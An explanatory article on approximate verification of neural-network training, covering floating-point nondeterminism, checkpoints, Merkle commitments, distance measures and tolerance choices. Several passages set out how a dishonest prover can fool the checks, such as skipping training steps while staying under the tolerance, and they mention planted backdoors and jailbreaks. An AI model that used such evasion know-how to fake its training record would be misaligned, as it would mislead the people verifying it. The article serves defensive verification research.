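# Approximate verification of training: accepting a retrained model that is close to the claimed weights

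## Why a retrained model rarely matches the claimed weights

Approximate verification of training checks a developer's account of how a neural network was trained. The checker takes a saved copy of the network from partway through training, repeats the next stretch with the same data and settings, and compares the result with the developer's saved copy from the end of that stretch. If the two are close enough, the checker accepts that part of the account. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) introduced the scheme under that name. Because of how computers add, an honest repeat seldom produces exactly the same numbers, so the check has to be approximate.

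### What a training run leaves behind

A neural network is a long list of numbers, its weights, together with a fixed procedure for combining them with an input to produce an output. Training usually starts from random weights and adjusts them in many small steps. In each step the program takes a batch of training examples and measures how wrong the network's outputs are on them, a quantity known as the loss. It then computes the gradient, a list with one entry per weight that gives how fast the loss would rise if that weight grew a little. Finally it moves every weight a short way in the direction that lowers the loss:

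wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − η·gₜ

Here wₜ is the whole list of weights after t steps, gₜ is the gradient on the current batch, and η, the learning rate, controls the size of each step. This method is called stochastic gradient descent because the examples are assigned to batches at random. Even small networks take many steps. One image classifier in the experiments of Jia and colleagues went through its 50,000 training pictures 200 times in batches of 128, which took 78,000 steps.

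The optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights. The formula above is the simplest one. Adam, a common alternative, keeps two running averages for every weight, one of its recent gradients and one of their squares, and uses both to compute the next update. Restarting an Adam run from the weights alone loses these averages, so the next update will differ from the original run's.

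Developers save checkpoints during training, mostly so that they don't lose the whole run in a crash. A checkpoint holds the weights at one moment and usually the optimizer's state as well. The steps between two consecutive checkpoints form a segment, with a recorded start w and a recorded end w'. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) uses the term training transcript for the full record, which consists of the data in the order of use, the code and settings, and the series of checkpoints. The settings include the random seeds, the numbers that start the program's pseudo-random generators. The same seed gives the same initial weights and the same shuffling of the data, so a transcript can fix all the apparent randomness in the program itself, but it is harder for it to fix the behavior of the chips.

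### Who checks whom, and about what

The prover is the party that trained the model and makes a claim about it. The verifier checks that claim. The same check can support several kinds of claim.

The original case was a dispute over ownership. Suppose someone steals a model, or its owner publishes it, and two parties then claim to have trained it. Both hold the final weights, but only the one that did the training should have a chain of checkpoints leading up to them. Jia and colleagues also considered outsourced work, where a model's owner has it trained on machines that the owner does not control. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) gives the example of an education start-up that pays a service to adapt a 70-billion-parameter language model to the start-up's teaching data. The service could add other data, plant a backdoor,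 or save money by stopping early, and the start-up would have trouble noticing.

Regulators and customers are interested in claims about training data. A developer may want to show which texts went into a model, for instance to show that it reported all the material on writing cyberattacks. *Training Witnesses* (2026) also addresses the negative claim, that a given piece of data was not in the training set. Claims about computing power matter for rules that apply only to training runs above a certain size. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, describes how a government could check compliance with such rules at home, or how one country could check another's compliance. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), the verifier likewise reruns randomly sampled parts of the prover's program.

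How hard a transcript must be to fake depends on what it is meant to prove. Choi and colleagues point out that, for ownership, faking it only has to take more computation than training the model would have. That is not enough for a regulator facing a state or a rich company that has computing power to spare and something to hide about its data. The transcript then has to withstand any computationally feasible forgery.

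### Why addition depends on order

Computers store weights and gradients in floating point, a binary version of scientific notation with a fixed number of digits. The 32-bit format keeps 24 significant binary digits, or about seven decimal ones. Near 100,000,000, the numbers it can represent are 8 apart, so the computer rounds 100,000,001 to 100,000,000. As a result, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. Both results follow the floating-point standard, which specifies how to round each operation, so changing the order of operations can change the result. Much of training uses 16-bit formats, which are even less precise.

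The effect on any one sum is usually tiny. In *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications*, Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues (2024) added up a million random numbers in 64-bit precision, then shuffled them and added them again. The totals differed by less than a trillionth. But a neural network consists largely of matrix multiplications, and every entry of a matrix product is a long sum, so a training step computes an enormous number of these sums.

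A graphics processor (GPU), the usual chip for this work, adds a long list of numbers by splitting it among thousands of threads that run at once and then combining their partial sums. In the easiest method to program, each thread adds its value to a shared total as soon as it is ready. The order in which threads do this depends on the timing of the run, so the same program on the same chip can return different last digits from one run to the next. Shanmugavelu and colleagues also asked whether these errors follow a bell curve, as people often assume, and found that they did for one summation method but not for the one that uses only a shared total. A tolerance set by assuming bell-shaped noise may therefore be unreliable.

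Moving to another model of chip introduces further differences. Srivastava and colleagues trace them to three sources that act together: rounding, how chips with different numbers of processing units divide up the same multiplication, and memory caches of different sizes and speeds, which change when operations finish. According to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026), the standard software libraries for matrix multiplication also contain many versions of the routine and choose among them by chip type and matrix shape, so they may choose different versions on different chips. Recent NVIDIA chips also commonly carry out "32-bit" multiplications in a shorter format that first cuts each input to a 10-bit fraction, unless someone turns this off.

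*Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) reports multiplying the row (65504, 1, −65504, 1) by the column (1, 0.001, 1, 0.001) on two NVIDIA chips. The large terms cancel, so the true answer is 0.002. An A100 returned 0.0020, but an L40S returned 0 because it lost the small terms when combining them with the large ones, before those cancelled. Plain left-to-right addition in 32 bits would give 0.001. The two chips' circuits add numbers differently, and changing the order of operations in software can't remove that difference.

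How the developer divides a job among machines also affects the result, because each division groups the sums differently. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) lists batch size and the version of the chip maker's software as other factors, though its list is for models in use rather than in training. It cites a test in which a large language model received the same prompt 1,000 times, with random sampling switched off, and produced 80 different answers.

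Even with the same model of chip, the same software and the same seeds, a verifier often can't reproduce a whole training step exactly, though it typically can reproduce a single matrix multiplication. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, started three runs of a billion-parameter language model from bit-identical weights, with the same code and seed, two of them on the same machine. After one step, at least 93 of the 99 blocks of weights differed between runs. They suspect a routine in the attention layers that adds up gradients in no fixed order, though their test did not isolate it. Engineers can force a fixed order, or record enough about the rounding to reproduce it, but doing so slows training or takes more storage.

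### How a last digit grows

A discrepancy in the seventeenth decimal place would hardly matter if it stayed there. It does not stay, because training feeds its own output back in. Jia and colleagues write the real training step as

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − η·gₜ + zₜ

where zₜ is the small random error that the hardware and its libraries contribute at step t. Two repeats of a run draw different errors, so after the first step they hold slightly different weights. The next gradient depends on the weights, so the second step pushes the two copies in slightly different directions, and then adds fresh noise on top. From there on the runs diverge for two reasons at once.

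Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, isolated the effect of a small change in the weights by removing all training noise. They copied a network at a chosen point in training, perturbed one copy, and trained both on identical data with deterministic arithmetic. Early in training, perturbing a single weight reliably led the copies to different solutions, but the same perturbation later in training did not. Pretrained networks were orders of magnitude more stable, though this varied considerably with the task. The distance between the copies did not grow exponentially, unlike in a textbook chaotic system. The mismatch a verifier should expect from an honest training run therefore depends on which part of the run is retrained, and a tolerance that suits the last week of training may be wrong for the first hour.

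### Hashes fix the record but cannot measure closeness

Verification schemes lean heavily on hashes. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string, commonly of 256 bits, in such a way that nobody can feasibly find two files with the same string. This makes it possible to commit to a file without showing it. The prover publishes the hash of a checkpoint today and hands over the checkpoint itself months later. The verifier hashes what arrives and compares. If the strings agree, the prover has not altered the file in the meantime. (For contents that an outsider could guess, the prover mixes in a secret random string before hashing, or else the outsider could simply test guesses.)

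A prover can commit to thousands of checkpoints by publishing a single string if it arranges their hashes in a Merkle tree. Each leaf is the hash of one checkpoint, and each node above is the hash of the nodes directly below it, so the single hash at the top, the root, fixes every checkpoint. In *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026), the prover publishes one root for every pass through the data. The scheme then chooses which segments to check using randomness generated only after the root is published, so the prover cannot prepare only those segments. Shavit proposes that firmware on the chips, rather than the developer, make the commitment by occasionally logging a snapshot of the weights in memory.

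A hash can't show whether two sets of weights are nearly the same. Changing one bit of a file flips roughly half the bits of its hash, without any pattern, so the new hash is as different from the old one as an unrelated file's would be. Good hash functions are designed this way so that the hash doesn't leak information about the contents. Srivastava and colleagues show how this affects disputes. In their protocol, an auditor retrains the model, builds a Merkle tree of the results, and compares its root with the trainer's. If the roots don't match, the two search down the tree for the first checkpoint where their results differ. Ordinary chip noise always makes the roots differ, so the search ends at some early checkpoint where nobody did anything wrong.

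So either the parties get rid of the noise, or the verifier has to work with the weights themselves. In the second case, the verifier first hashes the recorded start w and the recorded end w' and checks that the hashes match the commitment exactly. The verifier then trains forward from w to get ŵ and measures the distance between ŵ and w'. The tolerance δ applies only to that distance. The verifier, or some machine that both sides trust, must therefore see the actual weights. The checkpoints are also large. For a model with a billion weights in 32-bit format, a checkpoint with Adam's two averages takes up about 12 gigabytes.

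### Repeating a run and training a second model

"Retraining" can mean training a model independently or re-executing the original run, and arguments about verification go wrong when they confuse the two. Nguyen and colleagues open by remarking that recomputation cannot serve as a check, since two honest runs never give the same weights. That remark concerns independent training, so it is consistent with their system, whose most effective part is recomputation by re-execution.

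In re-execution, the verifier loads the prover's checkpoint w, restores the optimizer's state, and trains on the same batches in the same order until the end of the segment. The two runs differ only in rounding. Over a short segment, an honest prover can expect the reproduction error, which is the distance between ŵ and w', to be small.

In independent training, the verifier follows the same recipe but draws new initial weights and a new data order. The distance between the two finished models is the reference distance, and it is large even when both are equally good. This is partly because reordering the neurons in a hidden layer, along with the weights that connect to them, changes the list of weights but not the function the network computes. A layer of 1,000 neurons allows 1,000 × 999 × 998 × … × 1 such orderings, and nothing makes two independent runs settle on the same one. The models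 also behave differently. When Chang and colleagues gave independently pretrained models the same safety training, different trick prompts got past each model's refusals. A large distance from an independently trained model is therefore no evidence against the prover. Jia and colleagues treat two models about that far apart as unrelated, so a useful tolerance has to be well below the reference distance.

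Repeating an entire run from its original seed reproduces the initial weights and the data order, but noise accumulates over tens of thousands of steps. When Chang and colleagues repeated a full run with the same seed, the final weights were 94 percent as far from the original as those of a run with another seed. A verifier who compared only the final weights could barely distinguish an honest repeat from a separately trained model. Checking segment by segment avoids this because each segment starts from the prover's recorded weights, so earlier drift doesn't carry over. The verifier can't do this if the prover kept only the finished model.

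## Definitions: distance measures and acceptance rules

After re-executing a segment, a verifier has three lists of weights to compare: the recorded start w, the recorded end w' and the recomputed end ŵ. An acceptance rule combines a measure of the gap between ŵ and w' with a limit on its size. Jia and colleagues proposed the first complete rule as one step in a longer procedure, and later schemes mostly replace parts of that procedure.

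### The proof-of-learning check, step by step

During training, the prover saves the weights every k steps. At every step it also logs which training examples went into the batch, a hash of those examples, and settings such as the learning rate. After training, the prover encrypts the log so that only the verifier can read it, signs it, and publishes the result with a timestamp. Someone who later steals the final weights cannot copy the log or claim to have published first. A prover with private data may hold the examples back until the verifier asks for them, because the hashes prevent the prover from inventing data later to fit the checkpoints.

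This log contains weights and settings, which is enough to resume plain stochastic gradient descent. Nguyen and colleagues train their models with Adam, and they also save the optimizer's state and the state of the random image augmentation at the start of each segment.

The verifier begins with the first checkpoint. If the prover claims to have trained from scratch, these weights should look like random draws from a known distribution, usually normal or uniform. Jia and colleagues check each layer with the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between the cumulative distribution of the actual weights and the claimed one. The test converts that gap into a p-value, the chance that weights drawn from the claimed distribution would show a gap at least as large. The verifier rejects the proof if any layer's p-value falls below a chosen level, 0.01 in their experiments. Without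 this step, a thief could train a stolen model for a few more steps and claim that the stolen weights were a lucky random initialization. In their experiments, the weights failed the test after an average of seven training steps for one image classifier and one step for the other, when the networks were barely better than random guessing.

Because one failed layer rejects the whole network, the significance level needs to be corrected for the number of layers. At 0.01 per layer, an honest network with 50 independently initialized layers would fail about 40 percent of the time. Jia and colleagues mention a correction only for layers whose initial weights depend on one another, but independent layers need one too.

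The test also ignores how the weights are arranged within a layer. Choi and colleagues point out that an adversary can pass it with a "random" start chosen to be close to the weights they want to end up with. They propose computing the random seed from a hash of the training data together with a 32-bit number that the prover chooses. The verifier can then regenerate the initial weights and the data order and compare them directly with the record. Changing one bit of the data would give an unrelated start. If training began from an existing model, the prover must also supply a proof for that model, and so on back to a random start.

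Next the verifier re-executes some of the segments (Jia and colleagues take the ones with the largest displacement in each pass through the data). A segment passes if

d(ŵ, w') ≤ δ

where d is some distance measure. One failed segment sinks the whole proof. For the tolerance, Jia and colleagues give the condition

largest honest reproduction error < δ < reference distance

The lower limit keeps the verifier from rejecting honest provers, and the upper limit keeps it from accepting a model unrelated to the recorded one. The gap between the two should be wide, so reproduction errors are reported as fractions of the reference distance, ideally far below 1.

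The upper limit is weak, though, because a segment usually covers a small part of a run, and the weights move much less in it than the reference distance. Suppose the reference distance is 70 and the weights move by 2 during a segment. A tolerance δ of 5 satisfies the condition if honest errors are small, but a prover who did no training and recorded w' = w would have an error of only 2 and would pass. So δ also has to be smaller than the segment displacement. A single fixed value is hard to choose because the displacement changes over a run and typically shrinks as the learning rate falls.

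### Four distances

Jia and colleagues try four measures for d. For two lists of weights u and v with n entries each, they are:

- l1 distance: |u₁ − v₁| + |u₂ − v₂| + … + |uₙ − vₙ|
- l2 distance: √((u₁ − v₁)² + (u₂ − v₂)² + … + (uₙ − vₙ)²)
- l-infinity distance: the largest of |u₁ − v₁|, |u₂ − v₂|, …, |uₙ − vₙ|
- cosine distance: 1 − (u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … + uₙvₙ) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The l2 distance is ordinary straight-line distance, and ‖u‖ is the length of u, which is its l2 distance from zero. The fraction in the last formula is the cosine of the angle between u and v, so cosine distance is 0 for lists that point the same way, 1 for perpendicular lists and 2 for lists that point in opposite directions.

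The l1, l2 and l-infinity distances depend differently on how an error is spread over the weights. If a network has a million weights and each is off by 0.001, the l1 distance is 1,000, the l2 distance is 1 and the l-infinity distance is 0.001. If instead one weight is off by 1 and the rest match exactly, all three distances equal 1. The l2 distance is the same in both cases, although the first looks like rounding noise and the second looks like someone editing a weight.

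A distance means little unless the measure and the model are also given. For independently trained copies of a small image classifier (ResNet-20), Jia and colleagues found reference distances of 27,205 in l1, 71.4 in l2, 2.68 in l-infinity and 0.83 in cosine. For a much larger network (ResNet-50) trained on a different set of images, the l1 distance was about seven times as high, at 189,093, but the l2 distance was lower, at 58.2.

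### Dividing by the distance travelled

Two later rules deal with the problem of the unmoved checkpoint by dividing the reproduction error by how far the weights moved. Both use l2 distances, but one divides by the displacement in the prover's record, ‖w' − w‖, and the other by the displacement in the verifier's rerun, ‖ŵ − w‖.

Choi and colleagues divide by the average of the two:

‖ŵ − w'‖ / [ (‖ŵ − w‖ + ‖w' − w‖) / 2 ] < δ

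They require this to hold with high probability over the chip noise, because a single rerun is only one draw from that noise. (In their own notation ε is the tolerance and δ is the permitted probability of failure, which invites confusion with the δ of Jia and colleagues.)

Nguyen and colleagues divide by the recomputed displacement alone:

e = ‖ŵ − w'‖ / ‖ŵ − w‖

They accept the run if the largest e among the checked segments is below δ. With the start and data fixed, the prover cannot affect this denominator by changing w'.

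If the recorded weights never moved, then w' = w and e is exactly 1, so any tolerance below 1 catches a wholly skipped segment. The averaged version from Choi and colleagues gives 2 in this case, its maximum. The two rules also differ in how they treat undershooting and overshooting. If the recorded update points in the same direction as the recomputed one but is half as long, e is 0.5 and the averaged version is 0.67. If it is twice as long, e is 1 and the averaged version is still 0.67.

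This difference matters little for small errors. When e is 0.05, the averaged version lies between 0.049 and 0.051, but when e is 0.84, it can be anywhere from 0.59 to 1.45. A loose tolerance from one scheme therefore can't be used in the other without adjustment.

A made-up network with two weights shows all the measures side by side. Let w = (0, 0) and w' = (3, 4), so the recorded displacement is 5. Consider two possible results of re-execution:

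| Measure | ŵ = (3.3, 4.4) | ŵ = (3.4, 3.7) |
|---|---|---|
| l1 distance | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| l2 distance | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| l-infinity distance | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Cosine distance | 0 | 0.005 |
| Relative error, Choi and colleagues | 0.095 | 0.100 |
| Relative error, Nguyen and colleagues | 0.091 | 0.100 |

In the first case, the rerun went 10 percent further than the record in the same direction. In the second, it went almost exactly as far but turned by 5.7 degrees. The l2 error is 0.5 in both cases. Cosine distance detects only the second difference, because lengthening a vector does not change its direction. A verifier who relied on cosine distance alone would accept a single plain gradient step taken at a tenth of the declared learning rate.

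In this example w is zero, so the weights equal the updates. In a real network w is usually far from zero, and the cosine distance between ŵ and w', which Jia and colleagues compute, is then a poor measure of whether the updates point in the same direction. With w = (100, 0), w' = (100, 1) and ŵ = (101, 0), the two updates are perpendicular, yet the cosine distance between ŵ and w' is only 0.00005. To compare update directions over one segment, a verifier has to subtract w from both ŵ and w' first.

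### From relative error to an angle

A small relative error limits how far the recorded update's direction can differ from the recomputed update's. If a = ŵ − w is the recomputed update and b = w' − w is the recorded one, then ŵ − w' = a − b, and the relative error in the rule of Nguyen and colleagues is e = ‖a − b‖ / ‖a‖.

Picture a and b as arrows from the same point with an angle θ between them. If θ were 90 degrees or more, the tip of b would be at least ‖a‖ away from the tip of a, and e would be at least 1. So when e is below 1, θ is less than 90 degrees. The shortest distance from the tip of a to the line through b is then ‖a‖ sin θ. The tip of b lies on that line, so it can't be any closer:

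‖a‖ sin θ ≤ ‖a − b‖ = e ‖a‖

Dividing by ‖a‖ gives sin θ ≤ e, and therefore

θ ≤ arcsin e

A relative error of 0.05 means that the two updates differ in direction by at most 2.9 degrees. At 0.84, the highest tolerance that Nguyen and colleagues' calibration produced, the limit is 57 degrees. In the second column of the table, the angle equals the limit because the error (0.4, −0.3) is perpendicular to the recorded update (3, 4). The relative error there is 0.0995, and arcsin 0.0995 is 5.7 degrees.

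For the averaged rule of Choi and colleagues, which uses a relative error r, the corresponding upper bound on the angle θ between a and b is 2 arcsin(r/2), because ‖a − b‖ is at least (‖a‖ + ‖b‖) sin(θ/2). The bound is again 2.9 degrees at r = 0.05, but it is 50 degrees at r = 0.84.

The length of the recorded update must also be between 1 − e and 1 + e times that of the recomputed one, which is 16 to 184 percent when e is 0.84. A prover would not get even this loose a match by luck. Two random directions in a space of a million dimensions are nearly always within half a degree of perpendicular, and the update to made-up weights would have to point within 57 degrees of the right one. But a prover who does only part of the training can pass. In one of Nguyen and colleagues' tests, the verifier accepted a 50-step segment that a forger had stopped training after 35 steps, because the relative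 error was 0.58 and the tolerance was 0.65.

### What a threshold trades away

A stricter tolerance would have caught that forger, but it might also have rejected honest provers. Honest and false segments both produce a range of errors. The false rejection rate is the share of honest segments with an error above the tolerance δ, and the false acceptance rate is the share of false segments with an error at or below δ. Raising δ can only lower the false rejection rate and raise the false acceptance rate.

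If every honest error is smaller than every false one, using any threshold δ in the gap between them avoids mistakes on those segments. The condition of Jia and colleagues amounts to assuming such a gap, with independently trained models as the false records, which are about the easiest to catch. The false acceptance rate depends on the attack, and a cheater who knows δ can aim just below it, so a rate measured on one attack can't be assumed to hold for others.

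False rejections are easier to measure, but the chance of at least one grows with the number of segments checked. If a rule wrongly rejects one honest segment in 200, independently each time, then an honest run with 10 checked segments fails about 5 percent of the time, and one with 100 fails 39 percent of the time. Su, Yao and colleagues (2026) measured rates of this size in *OVIG*. Their rule, which compares gradients instead of weights, rejected up to 0.43 percent of honest steps before they added a safety margin. When they reused a limit calibrated on one dataset for training on another, it rejected up to 1.1 percent even with the margin. A verifier who checks many segments therefore needs either a very low false rejection rate per segment or a way to re-examine failures before accusing anyone.

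Sometimes the honest and false errors overlap, and then no δ avoids both kinds of mistake. *Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification* (Alimoğlu, 2026) gives an example from outside training. A language model answered each of 30 questions three times, and the difference in meaning between answers was measured by the cosine distance between numerical representations of the texts. Answers to different questions stood in for tampered ones. A threshold chosen on half of the questions rejected 1 of 45 honest pairs (2.2 percent) and accepted 1 of 105 false ones (1.0 percent) on the other half. The distances for the two groups overlapped between 0.577 and 0.651, so moving the threshold would only have exchanged one kind of error for the other.

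Fabricated answers to the same question were much harder to catch. When the verifier reran the model five times and took the median distance, 27 of 29 got through. More reruns give a better estimate of the distance, but that doesn't help if the true distance is below the threshold. Setting a separate threshold for each execution caught 19 of the 29 without rejecting any honest answers. The best single threshold that also rejected no honest answers caught 9.

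Choi and colleagues suggest something similar for training. If a segment fails, the verifier can retrain it several times and see whether w' lies clearly outside the spread of the results. This measures how noisy that segment is, rather than relying on a general idea of how noisy training is. It takes more computation and still can't detect a false record that lies inside the spread.

The scores of honest and fabricated runs can also overlap almost completely. Besides re-executing segments, Nguyen and colleagues tried to detect false runs from summary statistics of the gradients alone. Their forger skipped the end of training and filled the gap in the record by replaying earlier, genuine statistics with a little noise. They then measured how often a random fabricated run looked more suspicious than a random honest one. A perfect detector would score 1 and a coin flip 0.5, and none of their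 detectors scored above 0.56. If a threshold catches 90 percent of the fabricated runs and wrongly rejects a share f of the honest ones, the detector must rank a random pair correctly at least 0.9 × (1 − f) of the time. Since this can't exceed 0.56, any threshold that catches 90 percent of the fabricated runs also rejects at least 38 percent of the honest ones. A verifier in this position needs different evidence, because tuning the threshold won't help.

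### Comparing behavior instead of weights

People who use a model mostly care about what it does, so a verifier could compare outputs instead of weights. For classifiers, a simple output distance is the number of test examples to which two networks give different labels. *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019) uses this measure alongside the l2 distance between weights, and warns that l2 distance need not have any relationship to how similarly two networks behave. Its experiments trained pairs of copies from a shared point partway through a run. The later the copies split, the closer their weights ended up. But the l2 distance showed no visible change at the split point where pairs began to settle reliably into the same region of low loss, and it was still far from zero there.

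*A Metric Topology of Deep Learning for Data Classification* (2025) defines a related distance based on the probability that two networks classify an input differently. In an example with three networks, this distance was 0.14 for one pair and about 0.85 for each of the other two. It separated the networks by their classification results more clearly than Euclidean distance did.

Output distance is useful for comparing training runs that do not share their randomness. In *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* (2025), a client sends the same piece of training to several servers and compares the models they return. The paper's main measure, Zest, compares the models' predictive behavior. Distances between clean models were so similar that they fell into a single bar of the histogram, even though the servers' runs could differ in data order, image augmentation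 and chip noise. Distances involving a model with a backdoor varied widely. Each of the other measures the researchers tried also picked out the clean group.

Output distance has two serious weaknesses as a check on how a model was trained. First, it depends on the choice of inputs. A backdoor that responds only to a rare trigger may not change a single answer on 10,000 ordinary test pictures. Second, different training can produce similar behavior. Su and colleagues note that a provider can skip work or change the numerical format and still produce a model that does well on benchmarks. Weight distance is better for checking whether a particular training segment took place as recorded, because matching a long list of weights is a far stricter test than matching a set of answers. But weight distance can also miss a backdoor. Choi and colleagues concede that their method can't detect very small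 changes to the weights, and that such changes may be enough to insert one.

The rule that Su and colleagues propose falls between the two. The verifier re-executes the segment as usual, then computes the gradient of the loss at ŵ and at w' on the same batch and compares the two gradients. Their reason is that the gradient difference takes into account how the loss responds to an error in the weights. For a small error Δ = ŵ − w',

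gradient at ŵ − gradient at w' ≈ H Δ

where H, the Hessian, is the table of second derivatives of the loss, which describes how sharply it curves in each direction. Two errors of equal length can therefore give very different gradient differences. If the loss curves 100 times as sharply in one direction as in another, an error in the first direction counts 100 times as much.

They also avoid compressing the result into one number, since a norm can hide large differences in a few gradient entries among millions of small ones. Instead they sort the entry-by-entry differences between the two gradients and read off 23 percentiles, from the 1st to the 100th. They do this once for absolute differences and once for relative ones, and the segment passes only if all 46 values are within limits measured beforehand on honest reruns. Two gradient differences can have the same l2 norm, one spread evenly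 over all entries and the other concentrated in a few, and the percentiles tell them apart. (To save time the verifier may check only a random sample of the gradient entries, and could then miss a difference confined to a handful of them.)

The test can miss changes to the weights in directions where the loss on that batch is flat, because H Δ is then close to zero. Su and colleagues therefore limit their claim to deviations that are visible in the gradient.

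### Reordering hidden units

The most extreme disagreement between weight distance and output distance comes from the order of a network's hidden units. Take a tiny network with one input x and two hidden units:

f(x) = 2·σ(1·x) − 1·σ(5·x)

Here σ is a fixed nonlinear function. Listing the two inner weights and then the two outer ones gives (1, 5, 2, −1). Swapping the units gives (5, 1, −1, 2), which describes the same function because only the order of the two terms changes. The output distance is therefore zero, but the l2 distance between the lists is √50, or about 7.1, which is more than the l2 norm of either list (about 5.6).

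For a full layer, Choi and colleagues write this with matrices. If M₂ holds the weights into the layer, M₁ the weights out of it, and F is any matrix that reorders rows, then

M₁Fᵀ σ(F M₂ x) = M₁ σ(M₂ x)

for every input x. The layer's inputs and outputs are reordered together, and the effects cancel.

Training respects this symmetry. Let R(w) be the result of training from w on a fixed sequence of data, and let P be a reordering of hidden units. Then

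R(P(w)) = P(R(w))

Reordering a network's units and then training it gives the same weights as training it and then reordering the units. Choi and colleagues derive this from the way gradients behave under reordering, and they expect it to hold for all common optimizers. The order of the units at the end of training therefore depends on the starting weights. The usual random initializations are just as likely to produce P(w) as w, so an independent run is just as likely to end at any reordering of a given solution as at the solution itself. The unit that detects vertical edges might be number 17 in one network and number 402 in another. Subtracting the two networks' weights entry by entry would then compare unrelated weights.

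Part of the reference distance reflects only the arbitrary numbering of hidden units, which is also a reason to be careful about using it as a yardstick. In models without hidden units, the reference distance can instead be too small. Choi and colleagues point out that a linear model can reach nearly the same final weights from any starting weights. The reference distance is then close to zero, and the condition of Jia and colleagues may leave no room for a tolerance.

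Both runs of a re-executed segment start from the same w, so unit 17 is the same unit in both. Each training step updates the weights in place, and rounding noise shifts their values slightly without reordering the units. Entry 1,000 of ŵ and entry 1,000 of w' are therefore two versions of the same weight, and their difference is a meaningful error. If a prover shuffled the hidden units before recording w', the model would behave exactly like the honest one but fail the check. It should fail, because training from w on the recorded data would not have produced those weights.

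## Theory: what a match within tolerance proves

A check on a training record should keep two promises. Completeness means that an honest prover passes with high probability, and soundness means that a dishonest one fails with high probability. Choi and colleagues write them as

Pr(the verifier accepts an honest record) ≥ 1 − α

Pr(the verifier rejects a false record) ≥ 1 − β

where α and β are both far below one half. A record is false if it names a different dataset from the one the prover used. The second inequality has to hold for every forger with a feasible amount of computing power, including those who use tricks nobody has thought of yet.

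The tolerance δ affects both inequalities, although it appears in neither. A verifier can measure completeness by rerunning honest segments, but tests on known forgeries can't establish soundness. Choi and colleagues call their proposal a toolkit of heuristics and do not prove that it satisfies the second inequality. Nguyen and colleagues say that their system is not a formal proof system.

Shavit measures soundness by the computing time a forgery needs, calling a check F-hard if no forger can reliably pass it with less than F. Under this definition, a record counts as false only if its data or settings differ from the real ones by more than a set amount. Choi and colleagues' definition has no such allowance, but they concede that a verifier who reruns only a small part of training will almost certainly miss a dataset that differs in a few examples. Both papers assume a prover who cheats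 only when it expects to get away with it, so even a moderate chance of detection may be enough to deter it if the penalty is severe.

### Chance matches and deliberate ones

The best argument for comparing weights is that they would not match by accident. Shavit considers a shard, which is the part of a large network's weights stored in one chip's memory. A shard contains millions or billions of values, so even if the verifier rounded each value to a single bit, there would be far more than 2^1,000,000 possible shards.

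A tolerance hardly weakens this argument. For example, a relative tolerance of 0.84 accepts only updates within 57 degrees of the recomputed one. In a space of n dimensions, the share of directions within an angle θ of a given direction is at most (sin θ)ⁿ, for θ between 45 and 90 degrees. For a million weights, this bound is 0.84^1,000,000, or less than 1 in 10^75,000, so even a match this loose rules out made-up weights.

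A match within tolerance doesn't rule out a record that someone wrote to fit the weights. A forger starts with the finished weights and looks for a training history that leads to them. The number of possible weights doesn't limit how many histories can lead to the same ones. Nobody has shown that finding a second history for the same weights is infeasible, as finding a second input with the same output is for a good hash function. Shavit calls it "plausible" that finding a second legitimate transcript would be very difficult, but leaves the proof as an open problem.

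The prover can also forge a record more easily than a thief could, because it knows the true one. Nguyen and colleagues note that researchers have made records that pass a fixed tolerance with less compute than training takes. Srivastava and colleagues call weight comparison non-robust because such forgeries exist.

Shavit points to two advantages for the verifier. First, the prover has to commit to a record before it knows which tests the verifier will run, so the verifier can keep some of them secret, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does with some of its methods. Second, the chips could log a hash of the settings and training batches when training starts. The prover can't choose those batches to fit the weights in a chip's later snapshot, because it doesn't yet know what those weights will be. The second measure doesn't obviously extend to reinforcement learning, where the model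 generates its training data during training.

### When the check is empty

A prover who records w' = w without training passes if δ is at least s = ‖ŵ − w‖, the length of the honest update. A pass then gives the verifier no information about whether training took place.

Shorter segments leave less time for rounding errors to grow, but they also reduce s, so they don't necessarily help. The strength of the check depends on the ratio t = δ/s, and a match proves nothing once t reaches 1.

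Below 1 it can still be partly empty. Suppose the prover stops early and skips a share f of a segment's steps. If every step moves the weights the same distance in the same direction, the relative error is f. If the steps are all at right angles to each other, distances add by Pythagoras's theorem and the relative error is √f. A tolerance t therefore leaves room to skip a share of the steps between t² and t:

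| Relative tolerance t | Share of steps that can be missing |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.25% to 5% |
| 0.1 | 1% to 10% |
| 0.5 | 25% to 50% |
| 0.84 | 71% to 84% |

The partly trained segment that Nguyen and colleagues' verifier accepted was missing 15 of its 50 steps. Its measured error of 0.58 fits the right-angle formula, which predicts 0.55, better than the other formula, which predicts 0.30.

### From one segment to a whole run

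Most verifiers can afford to rerun only a sample of segments. If the prover never computed a share f of them, any one random draw finds a genuine segment with probability 1 − f. With k draws and a tolerance strict enough to fail every uncomputed segment,

Pr(the false record passes) ≤ (1 − f)ᵏ

Nguyen and colleagues use this bound to choose k. To catch at least 95 percent of records with a tenth of the segments missing, the verifier needs 0.9ᵏ ≤ 0.05, which gives k = 29. The required k doesn't depend on how long the run was.

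The bound holds under two conditions. First, the prover must commit the whole run before seeing any of the draws. If the draws come out one pass at a time, a prover who has seen all k of them knows that nobody will check the remaining segments. Second, the recorded end of each segment must exactly match the recorded start of the next, and the last segment must end at the delivered model. Nguyen and colleagues point out that their protocol as described lacks this requirement, so a prover could commit the segments of one run and deliver the model from another. Comparing hashes prevents this, and the comparison needs no tolerance because both values come from the prover's own record.

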